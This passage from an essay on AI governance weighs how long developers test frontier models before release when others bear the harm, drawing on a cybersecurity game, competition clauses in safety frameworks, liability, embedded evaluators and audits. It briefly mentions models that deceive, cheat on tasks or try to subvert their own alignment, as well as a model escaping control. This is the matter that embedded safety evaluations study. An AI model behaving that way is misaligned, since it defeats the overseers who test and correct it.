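Boehm also worried about representatives who are present only for show. He thought a qualified representative speaks for an organisation, makes commitments it will honour, knows what it needs, and is willing to work with the others. Few candidates to represent the public meet this standard. An outside evaluator such as METR has the knowledge, but nobody has authorised it to accept a risk on the public's behalf. A government agency has that authority but often knows less about the model. The company's own safety staff know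 the most, but the company can fire them.

Boehm added that too much participation can delay a project, and that risk should also determine how much participation there is. For example, a representative of the public has little to do at the review of a minor coding update.

### A head start for defenders

The most fully worked-out model of a developer's choice when outsiders bear the harm comes from cybersecurity. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and chooses how many weeks the defender will have a new model before the attacker gets it. Until then, the attacker has to use the previous generation.

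The defender and the attacker then race over the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take another nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch once it ships, and write a working exploit.

Each step has a fixed chance of success per week. Nobody has measured these chances, so Landolt and colleagues had five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimate them from benchmark results. With Claude Mythos Preview, the estimates were 31 per cent for finding a flaw, 26 per cent for writing an exploit, 31 per cent for writing a patch and 37 per cent for testing it. A step with probability p takes 1/p weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks to produce an exploit and the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. An attacker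 still using Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so on average the defender ships first.

When the attacker and defender both moved from GPT-4o to the better Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses barely changed. Giving the defender a head start helped considerably more. For two flaws, the laboratory's best choice was a head start of 24 weeks, which cut the defender's losses by about 3.5 units, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. For one flaw, the best choice was 12 weeks.

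The 24-week head start is the laboratory's best choice, but not necessarily the defender's. The calculation assumes that the laboratory counts the defender's losses in full and loses 0.05 units for each week it holds the model back, a figure that is assumed because no public data exist. The laboratory therefore loses 1.2 units by waiting and spares the defender 3.5. A laboratory that counted only a tenth of the defender's losses would value the same saving at 0.35 units, and would rather release the model to everyone at once than wait 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory weighing its own losses from delay may choose a shorter head start than is best for society.

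Anthropic actually gave defenders a head start of nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5. Mozilla used its early access to fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. The comparison with 24 weeks is loose, because the game leaves out both the filters that Fable 5 came with and rival laboratories. If a competitor releases an equally capable model in week six, the other 18 weeks of waiting protect nobody.

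### When a rival is less careful

Competition can also shorten testing by making each day of delay more expensive. Suppose a rival's launch raises the cost of delay in the first example from $10 million a day to $50 million. The developer that bears a tenth of the harm now does no testing, instead of testing for 32 days. If it counted all of the harm, it would still test for 46 days.

In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. METR said it had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. The reports are consistent with the arithmetic, but they don't establish that competition was the cause.

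That same month, OpenAI wrote competition into its *Preparedness Framework*. Under a clause on "marginal risk", OpenAI may relax its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- Relaxing the safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
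- OpenAI says publicly that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause's reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the same help elsewhere prevents less harm. The reasoning doesn't work for loss of control, because one company's model escaping doesn't make another's escape less dangerous. The third condition stops OpenAI from matching the least careful developer but allows it to be only slightly more careful, so that developer would still largely determine the standard.

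It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the clause in the next version of the framework. In May 2026 the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August it said it was rewriting the document, as Constantin reported, though it still used the existing framework to classify Astra on 1 September.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

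An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July) now sets out what the company will do in three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
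| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The gap is a close race against a careless rival, when pressure to shorten testing is strongest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it doesn't promise to. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if it looks small beside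 the risk from rivals' models. That promise is valuable because a risk that is small compared with everyone else's can still be far too large.

### Making the developer pay

Liability raises s, the developer's share of the harm. If courts reliably made a developer pay for all the harm its model caused, it would have a reason to test for 78 days without being told to. But a company can't pay more than it has, so a $1 trillion company facing a $10 trillion loss would still stop at 32 days. Victims would also have to prove that the model contributed to the harm, which could be difficult after an epidemic, and they couldn't collect anything if the catastrophe destroyed the courts.

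Charging the developer a fee before release, equal to the expected harm that remained, would avoid both problems. In the example, the fee would be $10 billion for an untested model, $2 billion after 32 days of testing and $0.2 billion after 78. The developer would then choose 78 days in its own interest, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself. But somebody has to estimate the remaining risk to set the fee, and with as much as $10 billion at stake, the developer would have an incentive to argue that the estimate was too high.

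Liability is therefore most useful for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for a company to pay for, such as a leaked customer database. The company's own estimates are also likely to be best for these harms.

### Putting outsiders inside the company

Outside assessors don't change what the developer pays. They change what other people know.

Until recently, outside evaluators' independence had clear limits. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

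In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access. The pilot OpenAI announced in November with four outside groups was much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment.

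Two of the agreements show how much "embedded" can vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to check how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. The investigation is to cover training, evaluations and internal use, and to examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

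Apollo Research also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. By 5 December its head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but under an agreement like METR's in June they might never have heard about the dispute.

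None of this gives an assessor the power to hold back a model. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators for a deeper test only "when available and feasible". An assessor can publish a warning, which makes a careless release worse for the developer if customers, investors or legislators read the warning and care about it.

### Audits and government tests

Illinois has gone further than California and New York, whose laws rely mainly on disclosure. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

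The advantage of a legal duty over an invitation is that the company can't withdraw it. But a company that releases a version every ten or twelve weeks will put out four or five between audits, so an audit will usually discover that a test was too short only after the model has been released. The audit can still improve the next test. Much also depends on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review, but it covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. A company could pass that kind of audit every year with a test period that was far too short.

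Government testing before release happens at the right time, and the testers answer to the public. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to do this work and to support independent assessors. Those institutions are not yet strong. In April 2026 the newsletter Transformer headlined an issue *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Two months earlier, the British and American institutes had only brief access to Claude Opus 4.6, which also suggests that government testing is still weak.

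More staff and earlier access would help, but it matters more what happens when the testers object. If the developer may release the model anyway, a government test is one more outside opinion, though probably an influential one. A government that can block the release takes over part of the decision and needs a standard for making it. An agency that had to justify each refusal could probably apply a risk limit or a list of required tests more consistently than a general power to refuse.

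### The developers' case for keeping the decision

Developers know their systems best because they have the training records, the earlier versions, the results from internal use and the people who built the safeguards. Outside reviewers have to learn much of this in a few weeks. A developer can also act on what it finds the same day, while a reviewer has to write a report. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of a risk report get 30 days to comment. Thirty days is reasonable for a report that appears every three to six months, but it would take up a third or more of the time between two versions of Claude Fable.

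Outsiders make mistakes too, such as the UK AI Security Institute's decision to leave internet access on while it tested Claude Mythos 5. Their results can also be inconclusive. METR produced two very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a company that had to wait for METR to choose between them might have waited a long time.

Developers also don't behave as though only profits mattered. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run without a regulator ordering either step. These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the formula, in which a company that bears a hundredth of the harm doesn't test at all. They are weaker evidence about what companies will do in a close race, since Anthropic declines to make an unconditional promise for that case.

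Reviewers have the opposite bias. An official may lose her job for approving a dangerous model, but few people will blame her for delaying a useful one. In the $10 trillion example, a reviewer who counts all of the harm but only a tenth of the cost of delay would require 124 days of testing instead of the best period of 78. That raises the total expected loss by about $0.3 billion. The developer that counts all of the cost of delay but only a tenth of the harm raises it by $1.3 billion.

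The comparison reverses for a minor model. The small update from earlier has an expected loss of $3 million if untested and a delay cost of $0.1 million a day. The same reviewer would require 54 days of testing instead of 8, which adds $2.8 million to the total. The same developer would release the update untested, which adds only $0.2 million.
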